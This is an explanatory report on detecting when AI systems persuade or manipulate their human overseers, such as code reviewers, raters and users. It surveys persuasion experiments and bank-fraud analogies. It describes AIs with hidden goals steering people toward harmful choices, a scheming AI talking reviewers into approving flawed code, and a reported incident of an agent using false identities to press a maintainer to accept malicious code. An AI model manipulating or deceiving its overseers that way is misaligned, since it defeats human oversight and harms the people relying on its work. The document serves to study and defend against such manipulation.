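# Detecting when human overseers of AI systems are being persuaded or manipulated

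## What a detector of steered overseers would have to find

Organisations that use AI systems depend on people to check them. An overseer is anyone whose judgement provides that check: a reviewer who approves an AI system's work, an operator who runs the system, a rater who scores its answers, or a user who decides whether to follow its advice. The check can fail because the system under review often also explains the work, answers the overseer's questions and recommends a verdict, and it can persuade the overseer in the process. Detection means finding out that this has happened, ideally before the overseer's decision takes effect.

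A code reviewer is the clearest example of an overseer who can be steered. A programming agent proposes a change to a company's software and attaches a note on why the change is safe. The reviewer can work through the code line by line, or read the note and skim the code. If the change contains a security hole and the note is convincing, a reviewer who skims will approve it. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) point out in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that the code may be part of the AI's own training, so a bad approval can weaken human control over the system that asked for it.

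A rater's mistakes have wider effects, because the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind of answer that raters score well. If persuasive wrong answers score well, training will favour them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Participants rated the misleading arguments for the conspiracy higher than the arguments against it, at 4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale. They were not scoring answers for a developer, but they were making the same kind of judgement.

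The third overseer is an ordinary user taking advice, who is usually the only check on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75% reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Nearly 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so part of the 75% may reflect how readily people say yes. The advice was rarely unsafe, and possibly nobody in this trial was manipulated, so high compliance alone is little evidence of manipulation.

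### Steering, manipulation and overreliance

Steering means moving a person's belief or decision toward a conclusion, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is unfair steering, which works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness in their judgement rather than by giving reasons they could examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes much the same distinction. On its account, rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The study treats deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

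Other definitions emphasise awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two accounts differ on whether a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway has been manipulated. The broader account is safer for detection, because a search limited to hidden influence would miss pressure that the overseer noticed but never mentioned.

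Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, whether or not the system tried to persuade anyone. A tired reviewer who approves a faulty change because the agent has been right for weeks has overrelied on it without being steered. The approval log would look the same if the agent had argued the reviewer out of a justified doubt. The two cases need different remedies, because rest and a lighter workload may help a tired reviewer but don't stop an agent from arguing dishonestly.

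### How persuasive AI systems are

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in AISI's influence experiments. In the largest study, summarised in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, more than 76,000 people each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

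Those experiments did not show how AI compares with people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift beyond that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

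| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically some 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
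| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | 13 to 14 |

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity. The speed and length of the AI's replies seem to explain most of its advantage. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

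These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points. The fading matters a good deal for elections but much less for oversight, because a reviewer's approval of code takes effect within minutes, long before the persuasion wears off.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to overseers, because the participants were members of the public discussing policy, with no professional duty to resist, and the researchers had told the models to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI without that instruction. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They found the AI far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but gave the charity similar amounts in all three conditions,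 averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance that someone in an AI company makes a decision that undermines control. The answers averaged 20 to 30 percentage points, with wide disagreement, and they are guesses, since the experiments on actual overseers have not yet been done. An AI has pressured a real reviewer at least once. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, an AI agent being tested with some safeguards disabled used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

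### Why a changed mind proves little

People in these experiments are persuaded mostly by information, or by what looks like information. This is the central difficulty for any detector, because good reasons change minds too, and an overseer who never changed their mind after hearing the AI's explanation would be useless. People do respond at least partly to the quality of reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when the justification was bad.

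The conspiracy experiment shows that a change in belief reveals little about whether the person was misled. In the first study, Costello and colleagues asked 1,092 people to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The sizes of the two changes were not significantly different, although independent fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Participants also rated the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

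Suppose someone built a detector on this data that raised an alert whenever a belief moved by 40 points or more. Two numbers describe how well it would work. The hit rate is the share of steered cases that a detector flags; here the cases to catch are the people whom the AI argued into a falsehood, and the detector would flag 7% of them. The false alarm rate is the share of the other cases that it flags by mistake. That would be 16%, because very large shifts were more common among people whom the AI had argued *out* of a conspiracy theory. The rule would do worse than a coin. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the detector, since the debunking AI was also free to lie, and about 12% of its claims were false. But its targets did mostly end up closer to the truth.)

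A third number, the base rate, is the share of examined cases that involve steering. Experimenters set it by deciding how many people to mislead, but nobody knows it in a real review queue. When it is low, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts.

Whether influence is manipulative can also depend on its purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. The message and the response could be the same in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues faced the same measurement problem in a study of 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. They measured how far beliefs and behaviour moved after a conversation, and called the result "persuasive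 efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because fair and unfair appeals may both have contributed to it.

So a detector needs evidence that the change came about because the overseer accepted something false, skipped a check they would normally make, or yielded to pressure that had no bearing on the question.

### Where a signal could come from

The easiest evidence to collect is the person's own report. An organisation can ask reviewers whether the AI pressed them, misled them or changed their mind, and those who noticed pressure can describe it in detail that no log contains. But people's sense of manipulation also depends on whether they feel agreed with. In the donation experiment, the more participants felt that an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers. A questionnaire of this kind would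 therefore miss flattery.

Reviewers' working behaviour can provide evidence even if they don't notice they are being influenced. Software can record how long a reviewer spent on a change, which files they opened, whether they ran the tests, and whether they justified an approval in their own words or copied the justification from the AI. A departure from the reviewer's usual habits is evidence that they skipped a check, but it doesn't show why, since overreliance on the AI would leave the same trace as manipulation.

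A detector can use overseers' decisions if there is something to compare them with. The comparison could be a seeded case, which is a test item with a known right answer placed among the real work, or the verdict of a blind second reviewer, who judges the same case without seeing the AI's arguments or the first verdict. If the two reviewers disagree far more often when the AI has argued its case to one of them than when it has argued to neither, the arguments are affecting decisions. Measuring decisions rather than opinions matters because an overseer's stated confidence in an AI system may be a poor guide to what they will approve. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes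 and its effects on behaviour.

Unfair means can show directly only in the conversation. In the first conspiracy study, about 27% of the checkable claims were false when the AI argued for the conspiracy, more than twice the share when it argued against, even though the size of the belief change did not differ. But Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A scan of the transcript can therefore identify a system that tried to manipulate someone, but the attempt may not have affected that person.

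Finally, an organisation can add friction and watch how the overseer reacts. Friction is any step that slows an action, such as a delay, a hold or a compulsory conversation with a colleague. An overseer with good reasons can usually give them and wait. The colleague has reason to investigate if the overseer repeats the AI's phrasing, goes back to the AI for an answer to the colleague's question, or insists that there is no time. Each of these reactions also has innocent explanations, especially deadlines.

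### What scam victims have in common with overseers, and what they do not

Banks have more practice than anyone who oversees AI at interrupting people who are being deceived. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim sends the money themselves because a criminal has deceived them about who will receive it or why. The bank sees a genuine customer, logged in properly, who wants the payment to go through.

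Manipulating an overseer resembles defrauding a bank customer in the ways that make detection hard. The target acts willingly, so the action passes checks on identity and permission. The target may also hide what is going on, sometimes after the fraudster has coached them to give false or reassuring answers to anyone who asks. A manager who questions an engineer's approval, like a bank employee who questions a transfer, has incomplete information and must decide whether to step in against the wishes of someone who may be right.

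The motives for concealment probably differ. A coached customer often knows that they are keeping something from the bank, whereas a reviewer persuaded by a bad argument has nothing to hide and will repeat the argument to anyone who asks. Findings about customers who lie should therefore apply to reviewers less well than findings about customers who sincerely defend a mistaken belief. The persuader's position also differs. A bank can advise a customer to break off all contact with a fraudster, but the reviewer has to keep using the AI system because it is useful and usually right.

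Employers are better placed than banks to gather evidence, because they can log the work, plant test cases and assign second reviewers. They may also have more decisions to examine, since a reviewer may make more decisions in a week than a bank customer makes large payments in ten years.

Payment fraud usually comes to light eventually. Money is missing, the customer complains, and a criminal received the transfer even if the police never find them. The bank can then go back through its records, mark which payments were fraudulent and work out how many its warnings caught. An overseer's error, however, may never be discovered. A flaw in code they approved may go unexploited for years, and if they decided to drop a promising line of safety research, there may be no settled answer to whether that was a mistake.

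## Why people seldom notice that they are being steered

The easiest way to find out whether an AI has steered an overseer is to ask the overseer. Overseers may miss the steering, notice it and resist, or notice it and yield, which means recognising the pressure or slant but still ending up where the AI was pushing. An honest answer to "did the AI try to influence you?" can reveal steering only if the overseer noticed it. Reports from people who resisted are useful because the same system may be steering their colleagues, but their own decisions need the least correction. A questionnaire would therefore be most valuable if steered people usually noticed and yielded, but in most experiments the majority reported no influence.

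(A few people fit none of these descriptions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that a user may never identify the manipulation and still reject the AI's framing.)

### Shopping with a biased assistant

Shopping experiments measure awareness well because the researchers choose which product the AI promotes and can compare what people picked with what they noticed. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the UK choose between two Haruki Murakami novels after chatting for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*). They had told the assistant to favour one novel subtly, without lying. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have picked the other book if the assistant had favoured it instead.

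Participants could then earn £2 by correctly saying whether the assistant had tried to influence them, and toward which book. About 39% missed the steering. Nearly all of the rest also named the book it had promoted, but as a group they still leaned toward that book. The steering seemed to work somewhat better on people who had missed it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The 61% is probably higher than an organisation should expect. The instructions told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, participants had only two books to be suspicious about, and they were paid for a correct answer. The study also had no group with an unbiased assistant, so we don't know how many people would have reported steering when there was none.

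*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic task. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the books counted as sponsored. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported any bias. In another group, whose chatbot was also told to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% reported bias.

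When people did notice the steering, about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored, so such reports are worth following up.

The transcripts may explain why there were so few reports. The tactics that best predicted that a shopper would choose a sponsored book were adding caveats about the rival books and describing them in short, flat terms. A shopper can discount a sales pitch much more easily than they can notice what an assistant left out about the alternatives. A reviewer reading an AI agent's comparison of two possible fixes would have the same difficulty.

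Salvi and colleagues warned one group about the promotion in advance and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, but 55.5% still chose one. In the *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) experiment, about half of the 179 participants noticed no advertising in a chatbot's answers, despite a disclosure. Participants generally saw the product mentions but didn't necessarily think of them as ads.

People notice steering more easily when the agenda looks out of place. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) tested 11 scenarios, and participants readily recognised unrequested Amazon recommendations as manipulative and distrusted a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor. This is only modestly reassuring for oversight, because reviewers expect to receive notes arguing that a code change is safe, so nothing about such a note looks out of place.

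### Advice with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the AI pushed people toward harmful options. The 233 participants worked through hypothetical scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase, for example, looked cheap but carried subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

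The researchers made three versions of the AI. One tried to help, another had the hidden goal of moving the person toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. With either manipulative version, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the purchase scenarios and 42% of the emotional ones. With the helpful version, they switched in either 28% or 36% of the purchase scenarios (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of the emotional ones. The list of tactics did not measurably increase switching.

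Most participants still found the manipulative versions helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of those who talked to the AI with only a hidden goal called it helpful, compared with 87% for the honest one. Some participants brought up ulterior motives without being asked. In the purchase scenarios, 13% (about 5 people) did so when the AI had only a hidden goal, and 29% (about 11 people) when it also had the tactics. The groups were small, but if the difference is real, the tactics made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective, and self-reports would mostly catch clumsy manipulators.

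The table gives a rough hit rate and false alarm rate for self-report in each experiment.

| Experiment | How people reported steering | When the AI steered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Direct question with a £2 bonus | 61% | Not tested |
| Salvi and colleagues, open promotion | Survey question | 22% | About 10% |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed promotion | Survey question | 15% | About 10% |
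| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Unprompted comment | 13–29% | 0% |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Unprompted comment | 8–10% | 2.5% |

The 10% figure is an inference from other numbers in the paper. It applies to the chatbot that listed sponsored books first without arguing for them, which is a mild form of steering. Based on these numbers, a questionnaire can barely distinguish concealed persuasion from ordinary product placement. Asking people to flag manipulation as it happens may not help much either. In the *AI Watchdog* trial (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 80% of participants flagged nothing.

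### An adviser that is always wrong

An overseer who works with the same AI system for months might learn to distrust it if it keeps giving bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

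In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the others never learned it.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
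|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people, including those given bare hints) | One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
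| 4, human adviser | One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the hardest test, because the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with about 95% confidence. With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of that answer, while one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%. That difference could be chance, but the always-wrong adviser's record clearly did not make it less persuasive.

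Participants could recognise some falsehoods without help. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But rejecting one bad argument didn't make them warier of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

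Part of the third experiment replaced the conversation with a hint that named an answer but gave no reasons. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. So most of the AI's influence came from its arguments, which people failed to see through.

#### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, participants discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. They agreed with the AI more often from the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human's. When asked afterwards, 94% of the people who had talked to the AI correctly said that it was one, so knowing this evidently gave them little protection.

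A good track record helped the AI but did little for the human advisers, possibly because they often couldn't explain even the correct answers. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The gap was smaller for the AI, though not significantly so, which suggests that someone used to spotting weak arguments from people may find it harder to spot them from an AI.

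#### Flattery and effortful thinking

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations to see what made an adviser persuasive. Flattery had the most robust link to success. If the AI flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, even after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it caused the persuasion. An AI also doesn't need flattery to persuade, since GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5. But the donation experiment suggested that when an AI does flatter, a questionnaire may well miss it.

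People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", were slightly harder to persuade. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Self-rated expertise in the subject gave no measurable protection, although participants with more of it tended to give better answers at the start. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about real experts. But it suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume a reviewer will resist persuasion because they know the field reasonably well.

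### What people say about an adviser, and what they do

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments often distinguished good advisers from bad ones better in their ratings afterwards than in their decisions. In the first experiment, people rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed its advice on the final question. In the second, where nobody received feedback, people thought the always-wrong adviser had made more false statements than the always-right one, but the two had persuaded them equally often. People seem to have partly noticed that the advice was bad and followed it anyway. Asking overseers how often the AI is wrong might therefore reveal doubts that their approvals don't.

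People without feedback, though, couldn't tell an adviser that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time. Even people who knew about the errors couldn't tell what had caused them. In the first experiment, participants thought the always-wrong adviser was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have instructions to mislead them. An overseer who can't tell the difference might file a bug report when a security investigation is needed.

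Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found nearly the reverse pattern. They had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for an assigned ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's circumstances and values, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. People who heard these tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A direct question about influence showed a change that ratings of the AI did not, so a questionnaire should ask about both. However, the task had no right answer, and people can feel influenced without feeling misled.

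People can also misjudge what influenced them even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked AI summaries and user reviews by how helpful they had been, and the researchers compared these rankings with each source's measured influence. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite error in about 5% of cases. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of simple tasks, but actual use was 47%.

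Overseers asked to explain a decision may give a respectable reason rather than the actual one. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people named urgency as the main reason they wanted help with an email, although urgency did not predict their choices at all. The paper suggests that stressful emails are easier to remember, and that people prefer explanations that make them sound like careful professionals. A reviewer who says "I checked the logic" may likewise be sincere but mistaken about what led to the decision.

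False memories also affect self-reports. In an experiment on labelling chatbots, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the control group remembered a label saying they were talking to an AI, though there had been no label. The error was harmless there because those people were mostly right that it was an AI. But a reviewer could also remember a warning or a check that never happened.

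### Doctors and drug marketing

Drug companies have spent decades trying to influence doctors, who, unlike the participants in these experiments, have a lot at stake and a professional duty to resist. Like overseers, doctors often have practical reasons to keep listening, because sales representatives also bring information and samples.

Most doctors don't think drug promotion affects them. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* cites a survey in which 61% of US medical residents thought it did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of their colleagues. Since the residents are one another's colleagues, many of them must be wrong about either themselves or their colleagues. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviewed 15 studies and found the same belief in all of them. In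 one, about 88% of respondents said gifts and company-sponsored lunches had no effect on what they prescribed.

*Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* reports that large US studies link industry payments to doctors with more prescribing of the promoted drugs, and that even a free lunch is associated with a change in prescribing. The likely mechanism is reciprocity, a felt obligation to return a favour, which a doctor may experience as friendliness. *Following the Script*, a 2007 account of sales representatives' methods, describes gifts, flattery and sympathy for overworked doctors as part of a deliberate strategy.

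These are correlations, and heavy prescribing may attract lunches as well as result from them, since *Following the Script* also says that companies concentrate on the doctors who matter most to market share. Still, the data match what doctors believe about their colleagues, not what they believe about themselves.

The surveys also suggest better questions to ask. In a study covered by the 15-study review, 36% of trainee eye doctors said they had changed their prescribing because of information from a representative, and 77% because free samples were available. The comparison is loose, since different residents denied being affected, but people may admit to a specific behaviour more readily than to being influenced. An organisation could ask reviewers whether they ran the tests themselves or relied on the agent's account of them. It could also ask whether the AI sways other people on the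 team, which would not identify a bad approval but might show that there is a problem to look for.

Even a well-designed question works only if people answer honestly. Everyone described so far probably meant to do so, but some fraud victims deliberately hide what they are doing.

### Why overseers seldom get the feedback that would help

The best evidence that people can learn to resist is the effect of feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Once participants saw the correct answers, four bad recommendations were enough to cut an AI's success from 67% to 21% in the hardest test. That is rapid learning, and it took place without any training in how to recognise manipulation. It was incomplete, however, since in the first experiment the always-wrong adviser still won over 61% of people on questions they felt unsure about. (The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched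 by chance.)

But this feedback was immediate, certain and available for every question. Jones and colleagues point out that such conditions are rare. People usually consult an AI about things they don't already know, the consequences of its advice may take months to appear, and many other causes affect the result.

Oversight also makes steering harder to notice, because overseers often can't find out whether they judged correctly. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a code change, the change never runs, so nobody discovers that it was fine. If a reviewer approves a faulty change, automated tests can reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. Raters may get even less feedback, because developers often collect ratings where they have no answer key and then treat the rater's verdict as the answer. Users who take personal advice can see how things turned out, but not how they would have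 turned out if they had ignored it.

Feedback could make things worse if an AI steers people only occasionally. The always-wrong adviser was easy to expose, but a system that is right about routine matters and misleading about a few important ones would earn a good record. In the third experiment, an AI with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of a correct answer when feedback had confirmed that record, and 38% when it had not. The fourth experiment found at most a modest gain in trust from a good record, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But feedback on routine work alone could lead an overseer to trust the system on the important matters where it misleads them. To prevent that, an organisation would have to plant some cases in which the AI argues well for a wrong answer, and tell the overseer the truth soon afterwards.

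## Coached scam victims and what happens when a bank asks questions

The participants in those experiments had little reason to lie about what they had noticed, but a customer about to pay a fraudster may have one, because the fraudster may have coached them. Interviews with victims show how people come to accept coaching, and banks' case files show how well staff have dealt with it.

### How a victim comes to protect the fraudster

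*The Psychology of Scams*, a report for the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews held in July and August 2022 with 20 victims of APP fraud, five each from impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. All of them had paid and later learned the truth, so their stories are better evidence of how coaching works than of how often it works.

Which? divides a scam into four stages. The fraudster catches someone at a bad moment, builds a believable identity, extracts the payment, and leaves the victim to discover the loss. Susan, 64, was looking after her father, who had just left hospital, when she got a message that seemed to come from her daughter, asking for £2,240 to repay a loan. She wondered what the loan was for but felt she couldn't go into it just then, and sent the money.

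Other fraudsters took months. Katie, 52, met a man online during a Covid lockdown and talked to him for a couple of months before he asked for £200 toward his daughter's medical bills. He soon paid it back, which made her trust him more, and then asked for sums that came to £4,000. Small first payments can also make the larger ones that follow harder for banks to detect. Investment scams often begin with payments too small to look unusual, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

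Many of the victims had doubts but often raised them with the fraudster. Kevin, 59, tested a woman he had met on a dating site by asking about obscure 1980s indie bands, and she always seemed to know the answer. When he asked whether she was genuine, she cried and he felt guilty. Ruth, 54, asked a caller from her bank's "fraud department" how she could know he wasn't a fraudster. He told her it was a good question and read out her recent transactions. He also said he had booked her a meeting at her branch on Monday, where she could raise any remaining concerns. By Monday she had sent him £9,000, and the branch had no record of a meeting. Asking questions made both victims more confident because the answers came from the fraudsters.

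Fraudsters also kept victims from telling other people. One told Remi, 30, that only ten people could join an investment, so he didn't mention it to friends or family. Francesca, 63, kept quiet without being told to, because she already feared her family would think she was desperate for dating online. The scam against Katie ended when her brother found out about the relationship and messaged the man, who promptly blocked her.

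By the payment stage, the fraudster could predict what the bank would do and tell the victim how to respond.

| Obstacle | What the fraudster told the victim |
|---|---|
| The bank's transfer limit | Pay in instalments, so that the hacker doesn't notice the money leaving (Aliyah, 19) |
| A warning on the first instalment | It will appear once, and I will remove it for the next payment (Aliyah) |
| A series of security screens | This one comes next, and this is what to press (Ruth) |
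| The payment reference | Don't mention cryptocurrency, because some countries restrict it (Bella, 29) |
| Another person in the room | Ask them to leave, because this is private (Aliyah, about her sister) |

The fraudsters usually gave victims an innocent reason for hiding something. Aliyah and Ruth thought they were following their own bank's instructions, so they didn't think they were deceiving it. The fraudsters' predictions also helped persuade victims. Aliyah's bank didn't repeat its warning for a payee she had already paid, but she took the warning's disappearance as proof that the caller controlled her account.

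Susan recalls a cashier asking something like whether she was sure the request was genuine. By then she was already sure, because she thought it came from her daughter.

### What the regulator found in 60 successful frauds

The largest recent review of how banks question coached customers is *Combating romance fraud* (2025), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. FCA staff visited six banks and payment firms, read their procedures, and examined 60 confirmed cases to see whether employees had followed those procedures. The victims had lost between £100 and £428,249.

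In 42% of the cases (about 25), the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation, often under the fraudster's influence. Some said they had met the fraudster in person or described a long relationship. One gave the bank fabricated documents to justify a payment.

Having fallen for a scam before was no guarantee against another. In 15% of the cases, the customer had already been a victim of romance fraud or another kind of APP fraud while with the same firm. (Customers who learned from a first scam and refused the second would not be in the sample.)

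The FCA chose only cases in which the fraud had succeeded, and it acknowledges that firms also prevent many frauds. We therefore can't use the review to estimate how often questioning works, because it leaves out the customers whom banks talked out of paying.

The selection also makes the 42% hard to interpret. If a false story helps a fraud get past the bank, concealment will be more common among successful frauds than among attempted ones. But the 42% is a share of all the cases, and staff may never have questioned some customers. One firm failed to detect six payments abroad totalling more than £131,000. Another customer made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000 before the firm recognised the pattern. The share of questioned customers who misled staff could therefore be well above 42%.

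Still, the FCA recorded no misleading explanation from the customer in more than half of the cases, and those customers lost their money too.

### Questions that failed

One customer made 15 international payments at a branch, totalling £190,000, and told staff that the money was for property in their country of origin, a common enough reason to send a large sum abroad. Staff did not ask to see the contracts and correspondence that a property purchase produces, or ask why the money was going to several accounts in different names.

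Another customer told the bank almost everything, including that they wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because their partner in the military could accept payment no other way. The warning signs included screenshots of the couple's conversations. Staff approved the payment without challenge and failed to identify the fraud in four interventions. Coaching can't explain this failure, because the customer honestly described a typical romance scam and staff didn't recognise it.

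A third kind of failure came from how one firm asked its questions. It relied heavily on standard scripts in its app's chat, and the FCA found missed opportunities and poor outcomes in nearly all of that firm's cases. The review doesn't isolate the cause. Fraudsters may find a script easy to learn and prepare customers for, and an employee working through one may also fail to follow up on a strange answer.

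Even a specific question can fail to reveal a scam if the fraudster has arranged for the reassuring answer to be true. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, considered a case in which a NatWest customer bought gold bars. Staff questioned him in the branch, and he said nobody had coached him. The seller was a genuine business and delivered the gold, so a check on the company would have found nothing wrong. The customer then handed the bars to the fraudster's representative. Asking what he planned to do with the gold would have been useful, though he might have had an answer ready for that too.

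### Questions that worked

The FCA also found employees who helped customers see through the deception by building rapport, pressing them on inconsistencies, and giving them something to check. Some suggested a reverse image search, which shows where else a photo appears online and can reveal that a profile picture belongs to someone else. Others helped customers run online checks that disproved the fraudster's story.

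In one case, an employee shared articles and case studies about romance scams and asked the customer to compare them with their own experience. When the employee phoned later, the customer confirmed their suspicions, and the firm prevented further losses. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes an HSBC customer who came to a similar realisation without the bank's help. She had been paying a fraudster since November 2022 and began to recognise the scam in September 2023, when she saw a television programme about romance fraud. A deception may be easier to spot in a stranger's story because spotting it doesn't require accusing someone you trust.

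Persistence may also matter. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. The FCA praises this as a commitment to breaking the fraudster's hold, but doesn't report how much the calls changed the victim's mind or how many calls it would have taken to change it.

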